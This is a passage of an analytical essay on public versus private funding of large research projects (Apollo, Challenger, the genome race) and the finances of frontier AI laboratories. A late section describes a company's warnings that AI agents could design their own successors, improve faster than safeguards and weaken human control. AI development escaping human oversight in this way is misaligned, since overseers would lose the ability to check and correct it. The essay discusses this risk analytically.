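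Governments spend more slowly without a race. NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, will have spent roughly $105 billion by its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*).

Congress can also stop a project before it has produced anything. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring of magnets under the Texas countryside, in which physicists would smash protons together to look for new particles. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to around $11 billion in 1993. By then the Cold War was over, foreign governments had contributed little, and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. In 2012, physicists in Europe found the Higgs boson,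 one of the particles the collider was meant to look for.

A company that loses one investor can look for another, but the Super Collider had no other source of money to replace Congress. A state laboratory for AI safety would have the same problem, and it would need Congress to keep funding it for much longer than the eight years between Kennedy's request and the first Moon landing.

If a technology is dangerous, it is useful to have a funder that can stop the work. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider and wrote off $2 billion, which a company's managers might find much harder to do. But Congress did this to save money, and the Manhattan Project, which was far more dangerous, kept its funding after the German threat had gone.

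### Pressure without profit

If the need to earn a return were the main reason for cutting precautions, a public agency should be much safer than a company. The Space Shuttle is a good test because NASA had no shareholders. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back burning gas in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

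NASA had promised that the Shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap. Flying more often would lower the cost of each flight, so the agency planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. Even the nine it flew in 1985 strained its staff and equipment, according to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The commissioners doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 flights scheduled for 1986.

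They found signs of the strain in many places:

- In October 1985, managers needed $285.3 million for spare parts and other support for the Shuttles, but budget cuts took away $83.3 million of it.
- Technicians took parts out of one Shuttle to get another ready. For Challenger's last flight they did this with 45 of about 300 required parts, and each removal was another chance to damage something.
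- Some staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious incident during an attempted launch three weeks before the accident.
- NASA held Challenger's flight readiness review while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. That Shuttle's boosters turned out to have eroded O-rings, but inspectors finished examining them four days after the review.

The Rogers Commission questioned everyone involved in the launch decision and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, opposed launching in the cold. The company first advised against a launch below 53°F (12°C), but its managers changed their minds while the engineers still objected. According to the commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the continuing objections.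 Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the conference call about the launch.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) was more explicit about the schedule, concluding that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches and that Congress and the White House shared the blame. NASA's contracts also rewarded companies mainly for meeting cost and schedule targets. Hart and colleagues described this problem, in which a contractor neglects whatever the contract leaves out. However, the committee put more weight than the Rogers Commission on bad engineering judgement, since NASA and Thiokol managers had known about the faulty joint for years and kept flying.

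A supporter of public funding could reply that NASA went wrong because politicians made it behave like a company. The committee wrote of pressure to become a "quasicompetitive business operation", and NASA was selling launches to satellite firms. I think this is only part of the explanation.

 

Some of the pressure came from science missions rather than customers. NASA planned to launch two probes in May 1986 with a new booster called Centaur, and if it missed the date it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. To save time, managers left out safety improvements planned for a later, military version. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add them. It also stopped launching commercial satellites on the Shuttle, yet in 2003 it lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts. In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*,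 the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that decisions by politicians, managers and engineers combined in similar ways to produce both disasters, and warns that NASA still faced economic strain and schedule pressure.

State funding did help after the accident. The government kept paying for the programme during the 32 months when no Shuttle flew, and the investigators published their findings. A company that depended on launch fees might have gone bankrupt or resumed flights sooner.

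The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a different problem, because it had to build up the nuclear power industry and also regulate its safety. Congress created this civilian agency in 1946 to take over atomic work from the Army, and the AEC took on both roles after a 1954 law let companies build nuclear power stations. A study it published in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Companies were unwilling to risk having to pay that much, so Congress capped the compensation for any one accident at $560 million. In the mid-1960s the AEC had the study updated for larger reactors. The new estimates were much worse, and the agency didn't release them until 1973.

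The success of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) depended on people accepting nuclear power, even though its officials owned no stake in the power companies. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. A government that owned an AI laboratory and also certified the laboratory's models as safe would recreate the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove.

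### What public research has returned

A state rarely earns revenue from the research it funds, but the wider economy may gain from it. Gross and Sampat measured these gains for the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed 2,254 contracts with 461 companies and universities during the Second World War, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The work produced many advances, including in radar and the mass production of penicillin. At the height of the effort, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

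The researchers divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they worked out the OSRD share, meaning the proportion of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then estimated this equation for 1930 to 1970:

ln(patents in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

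The cluster effect removes lasting differences between places and fields, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. βₜ then measures how much faster patenting had grown by year t in clusters with a larger OSRD share. It stayed close to zero until 1940, so patenting in these clusters had not already been growing faster. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. The growth came largely from firms and inventors who had not taken part in the war work.

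OSRD officials didn't choose places at random, so the result depends on the assumption that the clusters they chose would not have grown rapidly anyway. Gross and Sampat think this is reasonable, because officials wanted quick military results and paid little attention to later commercial demand. The method also measures the gap between clusters, which would widen if inventors moved from one county to another, even if the country as a whole invented nothing more. Much of the gain went to private owners, since many contracts let companies keep the patents. Senator Harley Kilgore objected to this at the time.

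The space race seems to have done much less for the economy. To separate NASA's effect from its habit of hiring firms that were already good at the work, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the skills a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had them. They compared these with other industries and places between 1947 and 1992. The two economists explained in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that space industries in the favoured counties grew by 35 to 50%, but neighbouring industries and counties gained little, and firms grew without becoming more productive. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about $0.30, according to Florida State University (2026), compared with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general.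 The study covers manufacturing in large urban counties, so it would miss benefits elsewhere.

Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. Whalley adds that people should judge such a programme by how much they value its mission. For a state AI project whose mission was safety, that would mean judging it by how much it reduced the risk of disaster, which patents and output cannot measure.

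Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole economy instead of particular places. They identified major postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies that were largely unexpected and unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracked productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) for up to 15 years after each change. When a rise in non-defence budgets increased the government's stock of research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years.

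From these responses they estimated a yearly return of 140 to 210% on non-defence research. A rough calculation shows why the estimate is so high. Excluding the effect of new roads, schools and other infrastructure, a 1% increase in the stock of non-defence research raises output by about 0.06%. That stock is worth only 3.9% of GDP, so a 1% increase costs 0.039% of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, or $1.50 of extra output a year for each dollar invested.

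This is hard to reconcile with the space-race study, especially as NASA received most of the additional money in Fieldhouse and Mertens's non-defence increases. One possible reason is that useful knowledge spread across the whole country, so comparing counties can't detect its effect. Another is that a few dozen budget decisions are too few to separate the effects of research from those of everything else that changed at the same time.

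Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign of lasting productivity gains from defence research, but their estimates of the return were too imprecise to be conclusive. They suggest that secrecy may be one reason, because other researchers can't build on classified work. A state AI project that kept its methods secret for fear of rivals or misuse might therefore benefit the economy much less than they estimate civilian research does.

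## What happened when a public and a private project raced to read the human genome?

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters of DNA. In 1990 the United States government and its foreign partners started the Human Genome Project, which aimed to read the whole sequence by 2005. In 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would do this in three years. The race is the closest thing to a direct comparison of public and private funding, because both sides were trying to read the same sequence at the same time, and scientists could later check both versions against a nearly finished one.

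### The two projects

The public planners expected to spend $3 billion over 15 years. According to the Department of Energy's *human genome project budget*, American spending rose from $28 million in 1988 to $304 million in 1998 and $437 million in 2003, for a total of about $3.8 billion from 1988 to 2003. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the work done in Britain. Press reports put Celera's budget at around $300 million. Comparing these totals makes Celera look far cheaper than it was, because the public money also paid for early maps of the genome, better technology and the genomes of simpler organisms. Much of that work was available when Celera started.

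The geneticist J. Craig Venter launched Celera with PE Corporation, whose sequencing machines the public laboratories also bought. Venter (2001) told a congressional committee that the goal was to sequence the genome and build an information business on it. According to Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Celera also applied for patents on genes and planned to develop its own products.

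In 1996 the leaders of the public laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequence online, free, within 24 hours. American policy had previously allowed six months. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of this agreement, traces the practice to an earlier project on the genome of a small worm. Celera proposed to release data every three months instead. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts that when the public side objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". The Washington Times (2000) reported that by April 2000 Celera had decided to release nothing until its map was complete, although a few early subscribers could already see some of the data.

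They also disagreed about method. Machines of the time could read only about 550 letters at a stretch, so both projects broke many copies of the DNA into random fragments, read those, and had a computer fit them together by their overlaps. But the human genome contains many near-identical repeats, and a computer can easily attach a fragment to the wrong copy. To avoid this, the public project first cut the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, and assembled each one separately. Celera skipped this step and tried to assemble the whole genome at once. It read both ends of fragments whose length it knew, so the computer could tell roughly how far apart the two readings should be.

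### How the race changed the public project

Scientists on the public project at first insisted that Celera was no challenge to them. Within months, their leaders had promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001 and a finished sequence two years earlier than planned, The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reported. They had previously aimed for a near-perfect sequence from the start, but now they wanted to put most of the genome in the public domain as soon as possible and fix the gaps and errors later. By spring 2000 they were reading 12,000 letters of DNA a minute, 20 times faster than three years before, according to congressional testimony published by the White House.

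Many observers gave Celera the credit for this. But US spending on the project grew by 30% between 1998 and 2001, compared with 37% in the previous three years, which suggests that Celera's influence didn't come mainly through American money. Better machines and the decision to produce a draft first probably did more, and the machines would have improved without a race.

Celera began reading human DNA in September 1999 and said the following April that it had finished reading one person's genome, though it still had to put the pieces in order, according to BioCentury's *Celera crosses finish line* (2000). On 26 June 2000, President Clinton announced the two projects' results together, with Venter and the public project's leader, Francis Collins, beside him (White House, *Remarks by the President*). Celera's scientists later wrote that the joint announcement followed long discussions about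 how to tone down the hostility between the teams. Celera had a first assembly and the public project had a rough draft, so neither genome was finished.

The two teams published their drafts in February 2001, and Celera then stopped sequencing. The public laboratories spent two more years filling gaps and correcting mistakes, and declared the work complete in April 2003. According to NHGRI, the US government institute that led the project, they finished two and a half years early and spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than planned. A company had little reason to fill the gaps and correct the mistakes, since a slightly better sequence would have brought in little revenue when a free one was about to appear.

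### Whose genome did Celera publish?

Celera could download the public data every day. The public laboratories couldn't use Celera's data because they would have had to promise not to pass it on, according to *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain*, from the Sanger Institute, one of those laboratories. Celera's own readings covered each letter of the genome about five times on average. For its 2001 paper, Celera added the public sequence, which was based on readings that covered each letter 7.5 times on average. It cut that sequence into artificial 550-letter readings, each overlapping the next by half, and fed them into its computer along with its own readings.

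In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), three leaders of the public project, argued that these neat overlaps implicitly carried the public project's assembly into Celera's. They tried the procedure on chromosome 22, which was already finished. When their program used evenly spaced readings, half of the rebuilt chromosome lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With the same amount of randomly placed readings, the figure was less than 2,000. They concluded that Celera had neither produced an independent genome nor really tested its method.

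Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002) that chromosome 22 was a misleading test. It makes up only about 1% of the genome, and most of the public data in 2000 consisted of short, rough, unordered pieces. When they repeated the experiment on all the public data and allowed for errors, the 421,000 fell to 6,800. By their account, Celera's 27 million readings had put the pieces in order.

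Everyone in this argument had a reputation at stake, and the best later evidence also came largely from people who had worked at Celera. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) compared the early drafts with the nearly complete public sequence of 2003. The public draft and both of Celera's published versions were equally good for practical purposes. By the paper's figures, each matched 87 or 88% of the 2003 sequence. About 79% of the matching sequence in Celera's versions was in a consistent order, against 73% in the public draft, but the public draft handled repeated sequences better.

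They also tested an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 from its own readings plus a small amount of public data for long-range order. It recovered 92.7% of the sequence, with 97% agreement on order. So the method worked, although the 2001 paper hadn't shown that. It was weak on long stretches of DNA that occur more than once in almost identical form, where Holding's *Refining the genome* quotes the geneticist Evan Eichler as saying it "fails miserably". The public project's scientists were right that Celera had relied heavily on their work, but some of them were too quick to dismiss a faster technique that most later genome projects adopted.

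### Did Celera's restrictions slow later research?

Celera's terms created something close to an experiment. If Celera read a gene first, anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence, until the public project read the gene again in 2002 or 2003 and made it free. Of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data, 1,682 were restricted in this way for a time. She compared what researchers had done with these genes by 2009 with what they had done with 2,851 genes that the public project released in 2001.

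| By 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with a possible link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

At face value, the figures suggest that the restrictions prevented about 1,400 publications and 40 diagnostic tests. But the public laboratories had targeted medically important genes, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera may have been left with less important ones. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001. The gap in diagnostic tests narrowed but was still 22 or 23% of the average rate. The gap in publications narrowed more, to between 12 and 15%.

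She then followed each gene over time, which removes any lasting difference in how interesting it was:

outcome for a gene in a given year = gene effect + year effect + β × C + error

C is 1 while only Celera has sequenced the gene and 0 once the public project has too, so β is the effect of Celera's restrictions. Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced publications by 0.11 per gene per year, about 45% of the average, and the chance of a known link to a trait or disease by 8.3 percentage points, or 22%.

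As a last check, she compared only Celera's genes with one another. The public project freed 1,047 of them from Celera's restrictions in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene didn't predict which year it was freed. Researchers were soon publishing on both groups at similar rates, but the genes freed in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link for the rest of the period. Researchers seem to have lost about a year of knowledge to the extra year of restrictions, and they did not make it up later. Williams put the overall loss at 20 to 30% of later research and product development.

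The effect was surprisingly large, given that academics could use the data for free and everyone knew the restrictions would end by 2003. Williams suggests several reasons. A company that wanted a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which might then develop the product itself. Many academics hoped to commercialise their work, and one scientist wasn't sure she was allowed to share the data with her graduate students.

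Some of the lost work probably moved to other genes, which would reduce the total loss. Even without that shift, a 30% reduction on 6% of genes is less than 2% of all gene research, so science may well have gained overall if Celera's entry brought the whole genome forward by even a year. Williams doesn't try to settle this, but she points out that the public could in principle have had both the earlier genome and open access to it by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data. The loss was small only because the public project kept going. If Congress had decided in 1998 that a private effort made the public one unnecessary, the restrictions could have covered nearly every gene, and for much longer than two years.

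A later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), found no comparable harm from patents. On average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment. Patented genes had been more valuable even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would mislead. The researchers instead compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications, and made use of the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others.

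The difference probably comes from what the two kinds of right control. A patent holder has to publish the invention, so other scientists can read it, and many academics ignore patents in their day-to-day work. Celera's contracts covered the data itself, which nobody could see without agreeing to the terms. The comparisons also differ. Celera's genes are compared with genes that were free from the start, while the patent study compares two groups that both went through an application. If the prospect of a patent deterred researchers, it would have done so in both groups, and the study would not detect the effect.

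### What became of the data business

Celera sold early access to genome data. Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn subscribed even though they knew the data would be public in about two years. Venter said they didn't want to wait. Early access would lose its value once the data became public, and most of Celera's gene patent applications also failed. The company turned to drugs and diagnostic tests, and Istrail and colleagues placed its three human assemblies in GenBank, the free public database. Celera stopped selling genome data in 2005, and Quest Diagnostics, a medical testing company, bought Celera in 2011.

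The public project did not depend on sales, and its supporters claim it produced an enormous economic return. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* cites an estimate by the research firm Battelle that $5.4 billion of federal money (in 2012 dollars) generated nearly $1 trillion of economic output by 2012. This figure is a poor measure of the project's own effect because it includes the activity of a whole industry, some of which would have existed anyway.

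### How much of this applies to AI?

Like Celera, AI companies build on decades of published research and keep much of their own work to themselves. Williams's results suggest that restrictions like Celera's can hold back outside research even when they are short-lived and academics are nominally exempt. For a government that wants independent scientists to study frontier models, the terms of access probably matter more than patents.

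The public project's most effective strategy, giving everything away, is harder to use in AI. Publishing the genome was safe and destroyed the market for a private version. A state laboratory that published its best models would also undercut private companies, but it would give those models to people who want to misuse them and to rivals who could build on them faster.

The public scientists had no investors to satisfy, but within months of Celera's announcement they changed their plans and put speed ahead of quality. This did no harm, because they could correct a rough draft later. A state AI project with private rivals might also put speed first, and some mistakes with a dangerous model could not be undone.

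Both teams also knew what they were trying to produce and when they would be done. Outsiders could check the draft genomes against a finished one, but no comparable reference exists for checking the safety of an AI model. The public side also had more money. The United States spent about $980 million on its project from 1998 to 2000, roughly three times Celera's reported budget. By contrast, Amazon alone now spends about as much every two weeks as the whole Human Genome Project cost American taxpayers.

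Finally, the worst either team could plausibly have done was publish a bad sequence or restrict access to a good one. The race is decent evidence about speed, quality and access, but not about which kind of funder would take more care to prevent a catastrophe, because neither team had one to prevent.

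## How does revenue keep a frontier laboratory going?

Unlike Celera, which could stop sequencing once it had published its draft genome, a frontier laboratory can't stop after one model. Its best model sells well until a rival releases a better one, and by then the laboratory needs a successor, which usually costs more to develop. It uses its revenue to pay part of that cost and to persuade investors and suppliers to provide the rest.

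Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, contains the most detailed public accounts. It is the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI hasn't published one, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

### From one model to the next

A better model brings customers. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, its first year of sales, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). In 2026, revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Anthropic attributes the latest growth to new models and products. Most of its customers pay by use, so they can leave quickly. Usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up most of the rest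 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

Revenue then brings in investors. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, so the valuation was about 25 times annual sales, which makes sense only if investors expect the company to become much bigger.

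Revenue and investors' money together pay for compute. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much its customers will use. In the third quarter of 2026 its guess was too low, and it took a $5 billion charge because it had to buy capacity at short notice. Guessing too high is expensive too, because under some "take or pay" contracts Anthropic pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

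The compute then produces the next model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Those customers paid $16.3 billion for services that used less than $3 billion of compute. Selling an existing model is very profitable, but developing a better one uses up much of the profit. Final training runs are probably a small part of research spending, as they were at the three companies Epoch AI studied.

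The cycle has become easier for Anthropic to sustain as its sales have grown. Its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

### Two sets of accounts

The table compares the two companies in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Most of OpenAI's come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

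| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |
| Operating result including pay in shares | $567 million loss | about $13.5 billion loss |

An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Both companies also publish or report an "adjusted" version that leaves out the shares they give to staff. OpenAI's shares for staff were worth $2.6 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Adding them to its adjusted loss of $10.9 billion gives the $13.5 billion in the last row. Anthropic's adjusted figure also leaves out a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to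 charity. People often mistakenly compare Anthropic's $567 million loss with OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss, although only OpenAI's figure is adjusted.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. This makes Anthropic look somewhat larger, but it can't explain a gap of more than $13 billion in adjusted results.

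OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion from the second quarter, but its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, so its loss grew in dollars even as it fell from 150% to 109% of revenue. OpenAI can keep operating at a loss only while outside funding covers it.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but most of it was an accounting expense rather than money spent. The company had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As its valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules count that increase as an expense. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit.

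### Where the cycle can break

The most obvious danger is a rival with a better or cheaper model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks when it came out in October 2026. OpenAI's growth in the third quarter came partly from aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, some businesses were already reconsidering their AI bills and looking at cheaper models when Anthropic first filed to go public. If customers decide that last year's models are good enough, a laboratory may never recover the cost of developing a better one.

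Suppliers can also break the cycle. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its business to compete better (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend on them less and have more control over its compute, Anthropic plans to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centres that other partners will build and manage for it.

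A laboratory can also lose revenue by being careful about whom it serves. EconoTimes reported that customers Anthropic had flagged accounted for 5 to 7% of its revenue. Anthropic said that tighter enforcement could affect its growth. At the third quarter's pace, that share is worth between $3.4 billion and $4.7 billion a year. A flag doesn't prove misuse, so cutting off every flagged customer would be a mistake, but the sum is large enough to make a manager want more proof before acting.

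### What would a pause cost?

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $67.8 billion a year.

But that number can make Anthropic's obligations look larger or smaller than they are. The payments run until 2045, and arrangements worth $213.8 billion either allow Anthropic to withdraw or begin only if certain conditions are met. However, about half the money is for the period up to the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed price.

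If compute kept costing 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $220 billion a year to support $105 billion of payments, a little over three times its third-quarter pace. It would get there in about nine months at that quarter's growth rate, or in three years if growth fell to 10% a quarter. Anthropic has signed contracts for a company much larger than it is now, so it could have trouble paying even if a pause only stopped its growth.

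The cost depends heavily on what the company pauses. If Anthropic stopped selling its models entirely, it would still owe $69.8 billion over the following 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue. By my arithmetic, its $146.6 billion would last about 20 months, not counting wages. This assumes that it cancels nothing and that the remaining payments are spread evenly up to 2030. It could make the money last longer by renting out idle chips, if its contracts allow that and it can find customers.

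Pausing only the training of new models would be far cheaper, because existing models would keep earning money. The company could use the idle research compute for safety work or to serve more customers. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause of this kind, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company can easily afford a delay of a few weeks, but a year's delay would let rivals overtake its models, and customers who pay by use would have little reason to stay.

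A pause by every developer at once would remove that danger, but it could leave a glut of chips because nobody would be training new models. A laboratory would then struggle to rent out the capacity it no longer needed. An agreement to pause might therefore have to let developers postpone their compute contracts. Otherwise, those with the largest bills would have the strongest reason to leave the agreement early.

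OpenAI has less room to pause than Anthropic because it has to keep raising money to cover its losses, and it raises that money by promising growth. Its investors might accept a pause that protected the company from a scandal or a lawsuit, but they have much less reason to accept one that mainly protected strangers, because, as with any external cost, they would bear little of the harm themselves.

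### The plan to automate research

Anthropic is also trying to make AI do more of AI development. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end point, "closing the loop", where AI agents build and train models themselves. An AI that could design and develop its own successor without human help would be capable of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that this wasn't inevitable but could arrive before most institutions were ready, and that it might make people more likely to lose control of AI.

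Closing the loop is a commercial plan as well as a scientific one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it is Anthropic's core business plan. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If he is right, Anthropic is telling investors that its survival depends on a technology it also considers one of the most dangerous.

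Anthropic added further warnings when it amended the prospectus in November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), gives the new passages in translation:

- Models may improve faster than Anthropic can develop and check the safeguards for them.
- Anthropic had previously failed to notice a large acceleration in its research when it happened, and it might again notice only afterwards.
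- Its next models may soon reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. No existing model had reached it.
- It does not intend to let Claude design frontier models by itself without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering changes to the policy to keep people in charge.

According to Deutscher, Anthropic was also considering human review and approval for some research tasks that its models currently do automatically. Such checks would slow the research, so they will be a good test of whether the company is willing to give up some of its commercial advantage.

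Sceptics quoted in the same Chinese report point out that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that "our product may soon improve itself" would excite investors. Companies also list every risk they can think of, because shareholders can sue over one they left out. But the admission that Anthropic missed an earlier acceleration is hard to explain as advertising, because it makes the company look less in control of its own research, and that control is what a safety-focused laboratory most needs to show customers and investors.

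### Does safety research need a commercial laboratory?

Anthropic defends its business by arguing that safety research needs frontier models. In its 2023 statement Core Views on AI Safety, the company argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that powerful AI was likely to arrive whether or not Anthropic helped to build it, and that a laboratory at the frontier could influence how the rest of the industry behaved.

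No donor is likely to pay Anthropic's compute bill of nearly $9 billion for half a year, so a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier needs customers or rich investors. Customers have an advantage, because a company with many of them can refuse an investor's demands. Few young companies have been in a better position than Anthropic to turn down money with conditions. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

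Doing frontier research can also give a laboratory something to bargain with. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called on AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. A charity could make the same request, but it would have no frontier research of its own to slow down.

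One good reply is that safety researchers need access to frontier models, which they can have without owning the company that sells them. Outside researchers can test a model's behaviour through an ordinary account, and with deeper access they can study its internal workings. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz. This reply works well for testing finished models, but less well for research on how to train a model safely, which requires control over the training and a lot of compute. Laboratories can also withdraw access whenever they like, unless a law or contract prevents it.

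Another reply is that a new competitor makes the race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities unknown, going from four teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%. However, the model assumes that all the teams are equally careful, and Anthropic argues that it would be more careful than whoever took its place. Its net effect therefore depends on whether its influence on other developers' precautions outweighs the additional pressure it puts on them, and nobody has measured either.

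Critics also doubt that revenue makes a laboratory independent. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone, so it now depends less on new investors but more on its suppliers, and it needs rapid growth to pay them. In October, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay it announced a month later counts against the strictest version of that reading, but a delay that short is only limited evidence.

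In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti makes a broader complaint about the company's prospectus. About 30% of it is about risks, but it treats harm to other people mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills among people who use AI. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else.

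This is a fair description of the external cost problem, but weak evidence that Anthropic ignores it. A prospectus is written to inform investors, so Anthropic's would look much the same even if the company cared a great deal about outsiders. Some of Chakravorti's examples of harm, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly accused people, have nothing to do with Anthropic. His proposal is still useful, because a company whose legal purpose includes the public benefit could reasonably be expected to report harm to the public in as much detail as harm to its shareholders.

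I find the case for having some safety researchers at the frontier convincing, but the argument that they need to work for a company with $895 billion of commitments is much weaker, because it holds only if there is no other way to give them models and compute.

### How customers change the research

Advertising is the clearest example of a laboratory changing its plans to earn more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 and by August expected it to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. That was about 2% of OpenAI's total revenue at the pace it reported in September, so advertising doesn't yet keep the company going.

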